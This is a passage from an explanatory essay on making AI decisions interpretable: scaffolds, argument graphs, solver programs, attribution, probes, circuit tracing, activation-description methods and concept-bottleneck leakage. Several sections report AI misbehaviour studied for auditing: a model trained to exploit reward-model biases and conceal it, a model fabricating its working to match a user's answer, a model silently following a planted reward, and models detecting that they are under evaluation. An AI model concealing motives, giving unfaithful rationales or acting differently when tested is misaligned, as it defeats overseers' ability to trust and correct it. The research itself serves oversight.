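The model now usually receives information about its role as an agent. A coding agent's prompt lists the tools it can use, which indicates that the model's output will have effects. Developers also train models on records of agents' work. For example, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained theirs on entire attempts at a problem, in which a model wrote programs, ran them and repaired them. The model's weights may still stay fixed while the agent runs, but training on such records has already shaped them.

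The two philosophers also suggested that the safest route might be to keep a model of about GPT-4's ability and improve its memory and tools. Developers have instead made the models much better at reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post written after OpenAI announced its o3 model, called this concerning, since its author had hoped that laboratories would rely on plain language modelling. Reinforcement learning brings back the problem of the Lego brick, because even if the user writes the goal in English, a training reward has shaped how the model interprets and pursues it.

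In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could say that a language model could not carry out long-term plans on its own. Today's reasoning models can work out plans of hundreds of steps in a single call. The scaffold then stores the finished plan, but much of the deliberation happens in the model's chain of thought or internal calculations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite GPT-4's resistance to biased prompts as reassurance about written reasoning, but this is weak evidence about the newer models.

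### Separating the evidence from the inference

Engineers can tie a decision more closely to the text by restricting what the deciding model sees. A simple way is to use two calls. The first receives the robot's whole log and copies out the lines that matter. The second receives only those lines and the safety rules, and decides whether to drive or wait:

- Log: battery 64%; order 4 minutes late; camera score for "person" 0.83; floor sensor reports aisle clear.
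- Selected: camera score for "person" 0.83; floor sensor reports aisle clear.
- Inference: a person may be in the aisle, so wait.

The late order can't influence the second call directly, because that call never receives it, but it could influence the first. If the model tends to leave out the camera score when an order is late, the second call will draw a sensible inference from misleading evidence. The scaffold should keep the full log so that an auditor can see what the first call left out. The second call is still a neural network processing text, and no rule determines what it will conclude.

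### Rationales with required fields

A scaffold can also make the model fill in a form before it decides. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a schema for recording an agent's commitments, including the "warrant", which is the often unstated premise that connects a reason to a claim. For the robot, the record might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot should wait outside aisle 7 |
| Reason | The camera's score for "person" is 0.83 |
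| Warrant | The robot must not enter an aisle that may contain a person |
| Evidence standard | A score of 0.20 or more means there may be a person |
| Counter-reasons | The floor sensor reports the aisle clear; the order is 4 minutes late |
| Context | Valid until the next camera reading |

A record like this is easier to check than "the shape could be someone crouching, so I will wait". A supervisor can dispute the 0.20 limit separately from the camera score, and can see that the model took the floor sensor into account. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard vocabulary for such records, which would let a program look up which beliefs led to a desire or what justifies a belief.

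Having a model fill in a form can also improve its decisions. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether pairs of proposed code changes would give the same test results, without letting it run the tests. In one pair, both changes were meant to shorten a year to two digits. Without a template, the model assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and judged the changes equivalent. When a template required it to trace each test, it found that the project had its own `format`, which would crash.

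The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 difficult pairs. It also raised the average number of steps from 10 to 28, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the template's format. The benefit varied by model. On a set of questions about code, Opus 4.5 improved from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 84.2% to 84.8%.

Requiring an agent to fill in a template doesn't ensure that what it writes is true. Ugare and Chandra write that with the template, the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but they also report that the model sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. In one case it carefully traced five functions, missed later code that already dealt with the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer. Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers, so their results don't show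 how often a correct answer came with a faulty rationale.

Some designs let a program check part of the reasoning's form. *VeryTrace* (2026) labels each step as a computation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion. A program evaluates the calculations, while deductions only have to follow standard patterns that make them easier to audit. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) has a verifier check every step. Each step must have an identifier, the earlier steps it relies on, a conclusion in formal language and the rule that produced it. The robot's last step would derive "wait" as the Lean proof does.

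The verifier can confirm that this conclusion follows, but not that the model reached its decision that way. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), which uses a similar format, the model first thinks in ordinary language and then writes out the formal steps. It could settle on an answer while thinking and write a valid proof afterwards.

### Graphs of arguments for and against

A designer can make the rationale determine the decision by not letting the model make the decision itself. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system called ArgEval that does this, and tests it on choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines, lists the treatments, and writes arguments for and against each one. It gives every argument a base score from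 0 to 1 and a formal condition that defines when the argument applies. For instance, one argument against a treatment applies if the tumour involves certain critical brain structures or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each new patient, a model extracts the relevant facts, a program removes the arguments that don't apply, and a fixed formula computes the strength of the case for each treatment.

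The formula first combines the arguments on each side. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is 1 − ∏(1 − vᵢ). Call the result v_a for the attacking arguments and v_s for the supporting ones. A claim with base score v₀ then gets this strength:

- v₀ − v₀ × (v_a − v_s) if the attack is stronger
- v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (v_s − v_a) if the support is stronger
- v₀ if they are equal

Suppose the claim "drive into aisle 7" has a base score of 0.5, and the robot drives if the claim's final strength is above 0.5. "A person may be there" (0.8) attacks the claim, and "the floor sensor reports the aisle clear" (0.25) attacks that argument. "This is the shortest route" (0.4) supports the claim, and "the order is late" (0.5) is later added as further support.

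| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A person may be there", after the sensor's report | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.6 |
| "Drive", when the order is on time | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) | 0.4: wait |
| Support for driving when the order is late | 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) | 0.7 |
| "Drive", when the order is late | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) | 0.55: drive |

A late order is enough to send the robot towards a possible person. Anyone can find this mistake by redoing the arithmetic, whereas in a language agent the same tendency could stay hidden in the network. Raising the base score of "a person may be there" to 1 lowers the final result to 0.475, so the robot waits, but one more argument for driving could make it go again. A rule that no deadline should ever override has to be a separate condition that the program checks before it applies the formula.

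ArgEval reuses the same arguments for every patient, so correcting one changes all later cases to which it applies. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability, and found that corrections prompted by a single case substantially improved the system's performance. ArgEval was also competitive with a reasoning model while using a fraction of the computation. Dejl and colleagues describe the graph as a faithful explanation, but this is true only of the step from the graph to the recommendation. A language model supplied the arguments and base scores, and the graph does not show why a score is 0.8 rather than 0.6.

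### Rationales that run as programs

A model can also write its rationale as a program. The agents that Ganguly and colleagues trained write in SMT-LIB, a language for stating facts and constraints, and send the result to Z3, a solver that determines whether all the statements can be true together. The robot's rationale might look like this:

```
(declare-const person_score Real)
(declare-const possible_person Bool)
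(declare-const drive Bool)

(assert (= person_score 0.83))
(assert (= possible_person (>= person_score 0.20)))
(assert (=> possible_person (not drive)))
(assert drive)
(check-sat)
```

The first three assertions give the camera's score, the evidence standard and the safety rule. The fourth states the proposed action, which is driving. Z3 returns `unsat`, which means the statements contradict each other, so the rules forbid driving. If an engineer changes 0.83 to 0.10, Z3 returns `sat`, so the rules allow driving. The scaffold should also run the program without the fourth assertion, because if the facts already contradict each other, for example because the model has entered two different camera scores, Z3 will return `unsat` for any action.

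Here the solver executes the text: fixed rules determine the result, and anyone who runs the same program can reproduce it. A language model only reads text, which may influence its output strongly, weakly or not at all. Most designs contain some of each:

| Design | Executed | Only read |
|---|---|---|
| Language agent | Code that stores and retrieves sentences | Goals, memories and plans |
| Form with required fields | At most, a check that the fields are full | The entries |
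| *VeryTrace* | Calculations and formal constraints | Deductions in ordinary language |
| Argument graph | Conditions, scores and formula | The wording of the arguments |
| Solver program | Every assertion | Names and comments |

An agent can run a program without basing its decision on the result. Ganguly and colleagues' agents read Z3's results, repair their programs if necessary, and then write an answer themselves. Such an agent could receive `unsat` and still answer "drive". It could also work out the answer privately and write a program that merely asserts it. Ganguly and colleagues trained only on attempts that passed a filter for being correct, non-trivial and grounded, which should discourage this but can't rule it out. For the robot, it would be safer for the scaffold to send Z3's result to the motor controls with no language model in between.

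Even then, the solver's result doesn't depend on what the names mean. Z3 would return the same result if the model had called the variable `wet_floor` instead of `possible_person`. Only the number 0.83, which comes from the camera's neural network, connects the variable to people.

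## The case for explaining opaque networks after training

Every design described so far still contains an opaque network that someone must study after training to learn how it works. Supporters of post-hoc explanation would study the whole system this way, so that developers could train the most capable network possible.

Post-hoc methods don't change the network, so researchers can apply them to models that people already use. Researchers also don't have to decide in advance what to look for. The robot's two-concept bottleneck left out ladders, but an ordinary network may have learned to respond to them, and a researcher studying that network could discover this.

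Post-hoc methods can also reveal that a model's stated reason is false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95 and said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation inside the network and found two parallel paths instead. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

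Another false explanation, unlike that one, could have done harm. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, but the trace showed that it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to reach that one.

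### Crediting the inputs

Input attribution measures how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Suppose a single opaque network controls the warehouse robot. It takes in a camera image and a motion sensor's reading, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for waiting. The image contains a shape, the sensor reports movement, and the score is 90. An engineer then runs the network again with the shape replaced by empty floor, the reading replaced by "no movement", or both:

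| Inputs present | Score for waiting |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Shape only | 40 |
| Movement only | 20 |
| Both | 90 |

The two inputs together raise the score by 80, but dividing the credit is hard because each has a larger effect when the other is present. An input's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average gain from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. Adding shape first raises the score from 10 to 40, a gain of 30, and adding it second raises the score from 20 to 90, a gain of 70, so its Shapley value is 50. Adding movement raises the score by 10 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 30, and the two values add up to the total gain of 80.

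With more inputs, the rule is the same:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v is the network's score, and S is the set of inputs added before input i. An exact answer requires running the network on every combination of inputs, which means more than a million runs for 20 inputs. Programs such as SHAP therefore estimate the values from a sample of these combinations. Gradient methods are faster. They calculate how much the score would change in response to a tiny change in each input.

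Input attribution does not reveal what happens inside the network. A value of 50 shows that the shape mattered, but not whether the network responded to it as a person or as a stack of boxes.

### Probes

A probe looks for one chosen property inside the network. Researchers run the network on many examples, save its hidden state h at some layer, and label each example, for instance according to whether a person is present. They then train a small classifier to predict the label:

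p = σ(w·h + b)

The list w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The network itself doesn't change.

Probes add little computation, so they are practical for monitoring a model in daily use. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that their safety team at Google DeepMind worked on probes and helped implement the company's defences against misuse of its models. However, a probe can only detect what someone thought to label.

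### Sparse features and the circuits between them

A sparse autoencoder finds its own features. It approximates a hidden state as a sum:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each feature i has a fixed list of numbers, dᵢ, and a strength, aᵢ, that varies with the input. Training keeps the error of the approximation small and pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The sum looks like the one in Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, but researchers compute it for a network that is already trained. They name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most.

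This describes the network's state at one point in the calculation. To follow the steps from one point to the next, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a related tool called a transcoder, whose features imitate what the network's layers compute. Tracing a circuit takes five steps:

1. The researchers train the transcoder on the network. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
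2. For a single prompt, they substitute the features for the layers they imitate. They add error terms to make up the difference, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's strength by the weight of the connection.
4. They remove the weakest parts of the resulting graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. They then label related features and group them by hand.
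5. They strengthen or suppress features in the original network and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues obtained one of their clearest results with a poem. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so it did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. Changing these features at the line break altered the last word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect.

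To test this more widely, Lindsey and colleagues activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning point in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, and it usually rewrote the rest of the line to lead up to that word. This is strong evidence that the features affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence that the model always plans its rhymes, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

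*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes in images as well as text, and it too relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

### Turning activations into sentences

Someone still has to interpret a graph of features, but a decoder produces sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations (its internal numbers) as input and answer questions about them. An engineer could ask whether the robot's network has registered a person. But the question itself may suggest an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions tests in which about half of the oracles' written answers were too generic to check.

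Anthropic's more recent method doesn't use questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for bringing ĥ close to h. No one knows what the correct descriptions are, so the researchers can't train on them, but they first train the verbaliser on another model's summaries of text because without them it sometimes drifted into gibberish.

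They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The strongest test of these descriptions was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in the reward models that developers use to train AI, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model and won the game if it discovered that the model's odd habits came from knowing about the biases.

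In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who could read descriptions of a model's activations, but had no access to its training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but auditors with the descriptions still failed most of the time. The result also depended on choosing the right layer. Descriptions of activations from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

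The descriptions also helped researchers investigate a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

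In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described this behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. One model had the correct cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did in six of ten. The descriptions may therefore have helped the investigators choose between explanations that someone could have guessed, rather than find a cause that nobody had thought of.

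### Rudin's objection and the disagreement among explainers

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against post-hoc methods in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Many of these methods fit a simple model to the outputs of an opaque one. If the two always agreed, Rudin argues, nobody would need the opaque one. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases. A defendant refused bail cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

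The simple model may rely on different inputs from the network even where their outputs agree. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin objects that the formula may have misrepresented the role of age, so that race appeared to matter when it didn't. She recommends interpretable models for all such decisions and argues that they need not be less accurate.

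Rudin's argument is most convincing for records with a modest number of meaningful columns, where developers can build a readable model. It has less force against circuit tracing, which isn't meant to summarise everything a network does. An incomplete account of a calculation can still be true and important, such as the finding that a model got its cosine by dividing the user's answer by 5.

A further problem is that explainers can disagree about the same decision. In the warehouse example, the engineer represented a missing shape by empty floor. Suppose a colleague covers the shape with a black rectangle instead. The network has never seen one and responds as if it were an obstacle, giving a score of 60 without movement and 80 with it. Three reasonable-looking calculations now give three different answers:

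| Method | Shape | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, shape replaced by empty floor | 50 | 30 |
| Fall in score when only this input is removed | 70 | 50 |
| Shapley value, shape replaced by black rectangle | −5 | 35 |

According to the last row, the shape made the robot slightly less likely to wait. Guide Labs, which sells the alternative and so has a commercial interest, objects that many common ways of removing an input produce something unlike anything in the network's training data, so the result shows how the network responds to strange inputs. Guide Labs' own model was trained to fill in blanks, so its training inputs included blanks.

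Defenders of attribution can rightly reply that the three rows are answers to different questions, and an engineer who states the question and the replacement can defend either of the first two. But someone who sees only the numbers won't know which question was asked. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2025) treats disagreement among explainers as a reason to design interpretable networks instead.

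People can also misread a correct explanation. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. The applicant will naturally assume that an even higher income would also work, and that the advice will still hold if other details change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that both assumptions can be false for a complex model.

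Guide Labs adds that two networks with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. This is a weaker objection to the explainers, because faithful explanations should differ if the networks rely on different parts of the input. It still matters to the applicant, whose explanation would depend on which of the two networks the bank used.

### Unused information and the unexplained remainder

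A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The robot's hidden state might reveal whether an order is late simply because that fact was in the input, so a probe for late orders could be perfectly accurate even if lateness had no effect on the decision to wait. Guide Labs cites research in which probes recovered information accurately even from randomised representations of text. A company that wants to detect misuse can argue that detecting the information is enough, since it only needs to know that a conversation is about weapons. But anyone who offers a probe's output as the reason for a decision needs further evidence that the network used that information.

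Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have a different weakness: they never reconstruct the network completely. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a small 18-layer model with transcoder features and no error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's for only 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out the tokens that the original predicted most confidently. Error terms close the gap, but nobody can read them. Reporting their size at least shows how much of the calculation the graph leaves unexplained.

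The graphs also omit how a language model computes its attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one token to another. Circuit tracing copies these patterns from the original model, so it shows what information moved but not why. In the cosine example, the researchers could not explain why the model attended to the user's suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes.

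It is also unclear whether the features are the units the network itself uses to calculate. Guide Labs points to evidence that two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. Google DeepMind's team, which has no competing product of this kind to sell, lost confidence in sparse autoencoders for practical reasons. Shah and Farquhar write that the team tried them on a variety of tasks, found mainly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

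The larger problem with text descriptions is that they can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often invented details, such as quotations that did not appear in the prompt. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were also more reliable. A reader can check claims about the prompt against the prompt, but has nothing comparable for checking claims about what the network was computing.

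Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a false description can still produce a good reconstruction, because it only has to contain enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a dog in the snow" whenever the robot's network registered a crouching worker, and at no other time. The reconstructor would learn to recover the right activation from those words, and the description would score well in training.

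Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, so the information is probably not in the exact choice of words. But a code could also rely on what the words mean. If a description of a dog in the snow identified an unrelated activation, it would do so just as well in French. Later research also suggests that better reconstruction does not always make descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing trained such a system on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less informative on two of their tests, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

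This problem has partial remedies. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones briefly at the end of training, which made the claims they could check substantially more accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reconstruction target with a richer one and slowed the growth of invented claims.

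### Testing explanations by intervention

Researchers who use these methods generally accept that an explanation is only a hypothesis until someone changes the supposed cause and observes the effect. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own graphs as hypotheses in this sense. A successful test shows that the effect depends on the supposed cause, at least in the cases tested.

Karvonen and colleagues used this standard to compare three tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of them. An AI agent first searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of outputs for a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b` and left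 the arithmetic alone, the mistake occurred once in 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

The researchers turned these experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would substantially change a behaviour. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each claim was true. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

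This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to read a model's reasons directly from its activations. It doesn't apply to every post-hoc method, because Karvonen and colleagues did not let the second agent change the network's activations, which excluded the most informative step in circuit tracing. They also studied behaviours whose causes anyone can find by editing the prompt, for about $1 to $2 each. The tools would be more valuable where prompt editing can't find the cause.

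One such case is a model that behaves well in a safety test because it has detected that it is being tested, without writing that down. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned an evaluation on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When researchers pushed the activations towards or away from the pattern associated with being tested, these mentions became more or less common in all six evaluations they tried. The descriptions therefore seem to track something real in the network, though this doesn't establish that it affected the model's behaviour.

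For a simpler case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test the effect on behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at a single token. The model then became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

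## Do decisions depend on the named concepts and symbols?

Editing a score in a concept bottleneck can change the answer, but that does not guarantee that a score labelled "person" measures whether a person is present. The score may also carry other information, or training may have given it a different meaning.

### How a score can smuggle in the answer

The warehouse robot should wait for a ladder lying across the aisle, but its formula has no concept for ladders:

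wait score = −2 + 5 × person + 1 × wet floor

With joint training, the camera network can learn to score "person" at 0.45 whenever it detects a ladder. On a dry floor, this happens:

| In the aisle | "Person" score | Read as | Wait score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | No person | −1.75 | Drive |
| Ladder | 0.45 | No person | 0.25 | Wait |
| Worker | 0.95 | Person | 2.75 | Wait |

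All three decisions are correct. If an auditor counts concept scores above 0.5 as "yes", the concept is correct every time too. But the concept score also carries information about ladders, which is called leakage. If a supervisor sees that nobody is in the aisle and corrects the concept score from 0.45 to 0, the wait score falls to −2 and the robot drives into the ladder.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. Suppose the three situations are equally common. Someone who knew only whether a person was there would always be right about the worker and right half the time about the other two, which is 67% overall. The robot is right 100% of the time, so its leakage is 33 percentage points.

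Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure based on information:

task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct answer y, and I is how much learning the score ĉ or the true concept c reduces it. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The true concept removes 0.25 bits and the score removes all 0.92, so the leakage is (0.92 − 0.25) / 0.92 = 0.73. A similar formula covers scores that carry information about other concepts.

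*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that this is a flaw in the basic design. Standard training rewards each concept's score for predicting that concept, but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, the score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective. The paper proposes an extra penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. An empty aisle and an aisle with a ladder both contain no person, so the penalty would push their "person" scores together. The score would then reflect only whether a person is present, but the robot would no longer stop for ladders.

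### An audit of the bird benchmark

Researchers usually test concept bottlenecks on CUB, the set of nearly 12,000 bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined how much of these models' accuracy the concepts could explain. They gave several classifiers the concept labels that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph, but not the image. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for concept models are commonly 70% or more.

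Some of the difference may be legitimate, because only one annotator labelled each photograph and a yes-or-no label can't record exactly how curved a beak is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling.

The training labels give a stronger reason for suspicion. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. These class-level labels agree with the labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. For example, a bird may be hiding its legs, or it may be a female whose plumage differs from the male's. A model that scored only what was visible would therefore match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, but the audited models matched about 95%. To do that, a model has to use cues to the species and then score the attributes typical of it, visible or not, which reverses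 the order of reasoning that a bottleneck is supposed to impose.

To find out where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained networks to predict the concepts, froze them, and then tried to identify the species from the concept scores alone. They varied how much of the image each feature could cover:

| Area covered by each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
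|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the score for a curved beak has to come from one small area. The species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, not far above what the true labels support. Some of this fall reflects lost information about the concepts themselves, because a small patch can miss a shape or a pattern, and the networks may also have differed in other ways. But when the researchers trained the 33-pixel network to identify species as well as concepts, its scores predicted the species better and the concepts they were named after less well. Species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

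A small patch can also be in the wrong place. With class-level labels, the scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but the scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head is the best clue to the species, so the network often used it to predict the colour of the wings or tail. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46%.

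In concept embedding models, the final step also receives lists of numbers that people can't interpret. One such model identified 76.9% of species, but its displayed scores were enough to identify only 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the gap grew to 15 points, compared with 1 to 4 points for ordinary bottleneck models. When the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the embedding model changed its species prediction in 19.4% of cases. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone reading the scores would have had little idea why the prediction had changed.

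The audit covers one dataset with unusually poor labels, so its figures may not apply to knee x-rays or warehouses. But it undermines the use of high accuracy on CUB as evidence that a model reasons through its concepts.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Neurosymbolic systems can fail even when no extra information passes through their symbols. In a standard test, a neural network reads two handwritten digits and a program adds them. During training, the system learns the correct total but not which digit is which. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a version with only four sums:

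| Images | Correct meanings | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 4 and 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| 2 and 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |

Each sum pairs a 0, 2 or 4 with a 6 or 8. Adding 5 to every digit in the first group and subtracting 5 from every digit in the second leaves all the totals unchanged. In the experiments, networks often learned these shifted values instead of the true ones. Their totals were still correct, so training did not penalize the error.

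This is a reasoning shortcut, and it shows up when the task changes. The network would read a 6 and an 8 as a 1 and a 3, and add them to get 4 instead of 14. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports similar failures when concepts learned through addition were reused for multiplication.

More varied training data can remove the ambiguity. Adding 6 + 8 = 14 to the four sums, or telling the network that one of the images is a 6, would rule out the swapped meanings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem engineers can solve in advance by checking whether the rules and examples allow exactly one meaning for each symbol. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that digit addition is provably free of shortcuts if the training data contains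 every pair of digits. By contrast, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses a version with only four combinations so that some digits stay ambiguous.

For other rules, even complete data is not enough to determine the concepts a network learns. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that learns from correct driving decisions. If the car must stop for pedestrians and red lights, a network that confuses the two will still stop whenever it should, in every possible combination. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes that, in general, the answers alone are not enough to identify the correct concepts.

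The same mistake could defeat most of the safeguards around a BDI agent. Suppose the warehouse robot has a rule to wait for both people and ladders, and its detector learned its symbols only from correct decisions to drive or wait. The detector might record `ladder(aisle7)` when it detects a worker and `possible_person(aisle7)` when it detects a ladder, and the robot would still never make a wrong decision. Then a programmer adds a plan for pushing ladders aside. The next time a worker is in the aisle, the robot drives at them and logs "ladder in aisle 7, moving it".

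If an engineer tested this robot by overwriting its beliefs, its actions would change exactly as expected. A model checker could correctly prove that it never enters an aisle while it believes a person may be there. A plan validator would also accept the plan, because the robot's stored facts include a ladder in the aisle. The decision depends on the displayed reason, but the reason is false, and the only way to find out is to check what is in the aisle.

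This swap is unlikely if engineers train the detector on images that people have labelled "person" and "ladder". The detector can still rely on the wrong cue, such as a high-visibility jacket, much as the bird models relied on the head. The risk is greater in systems that learn their symbols from final answers to save the cost of labelling.

### The case for keeping some leakage

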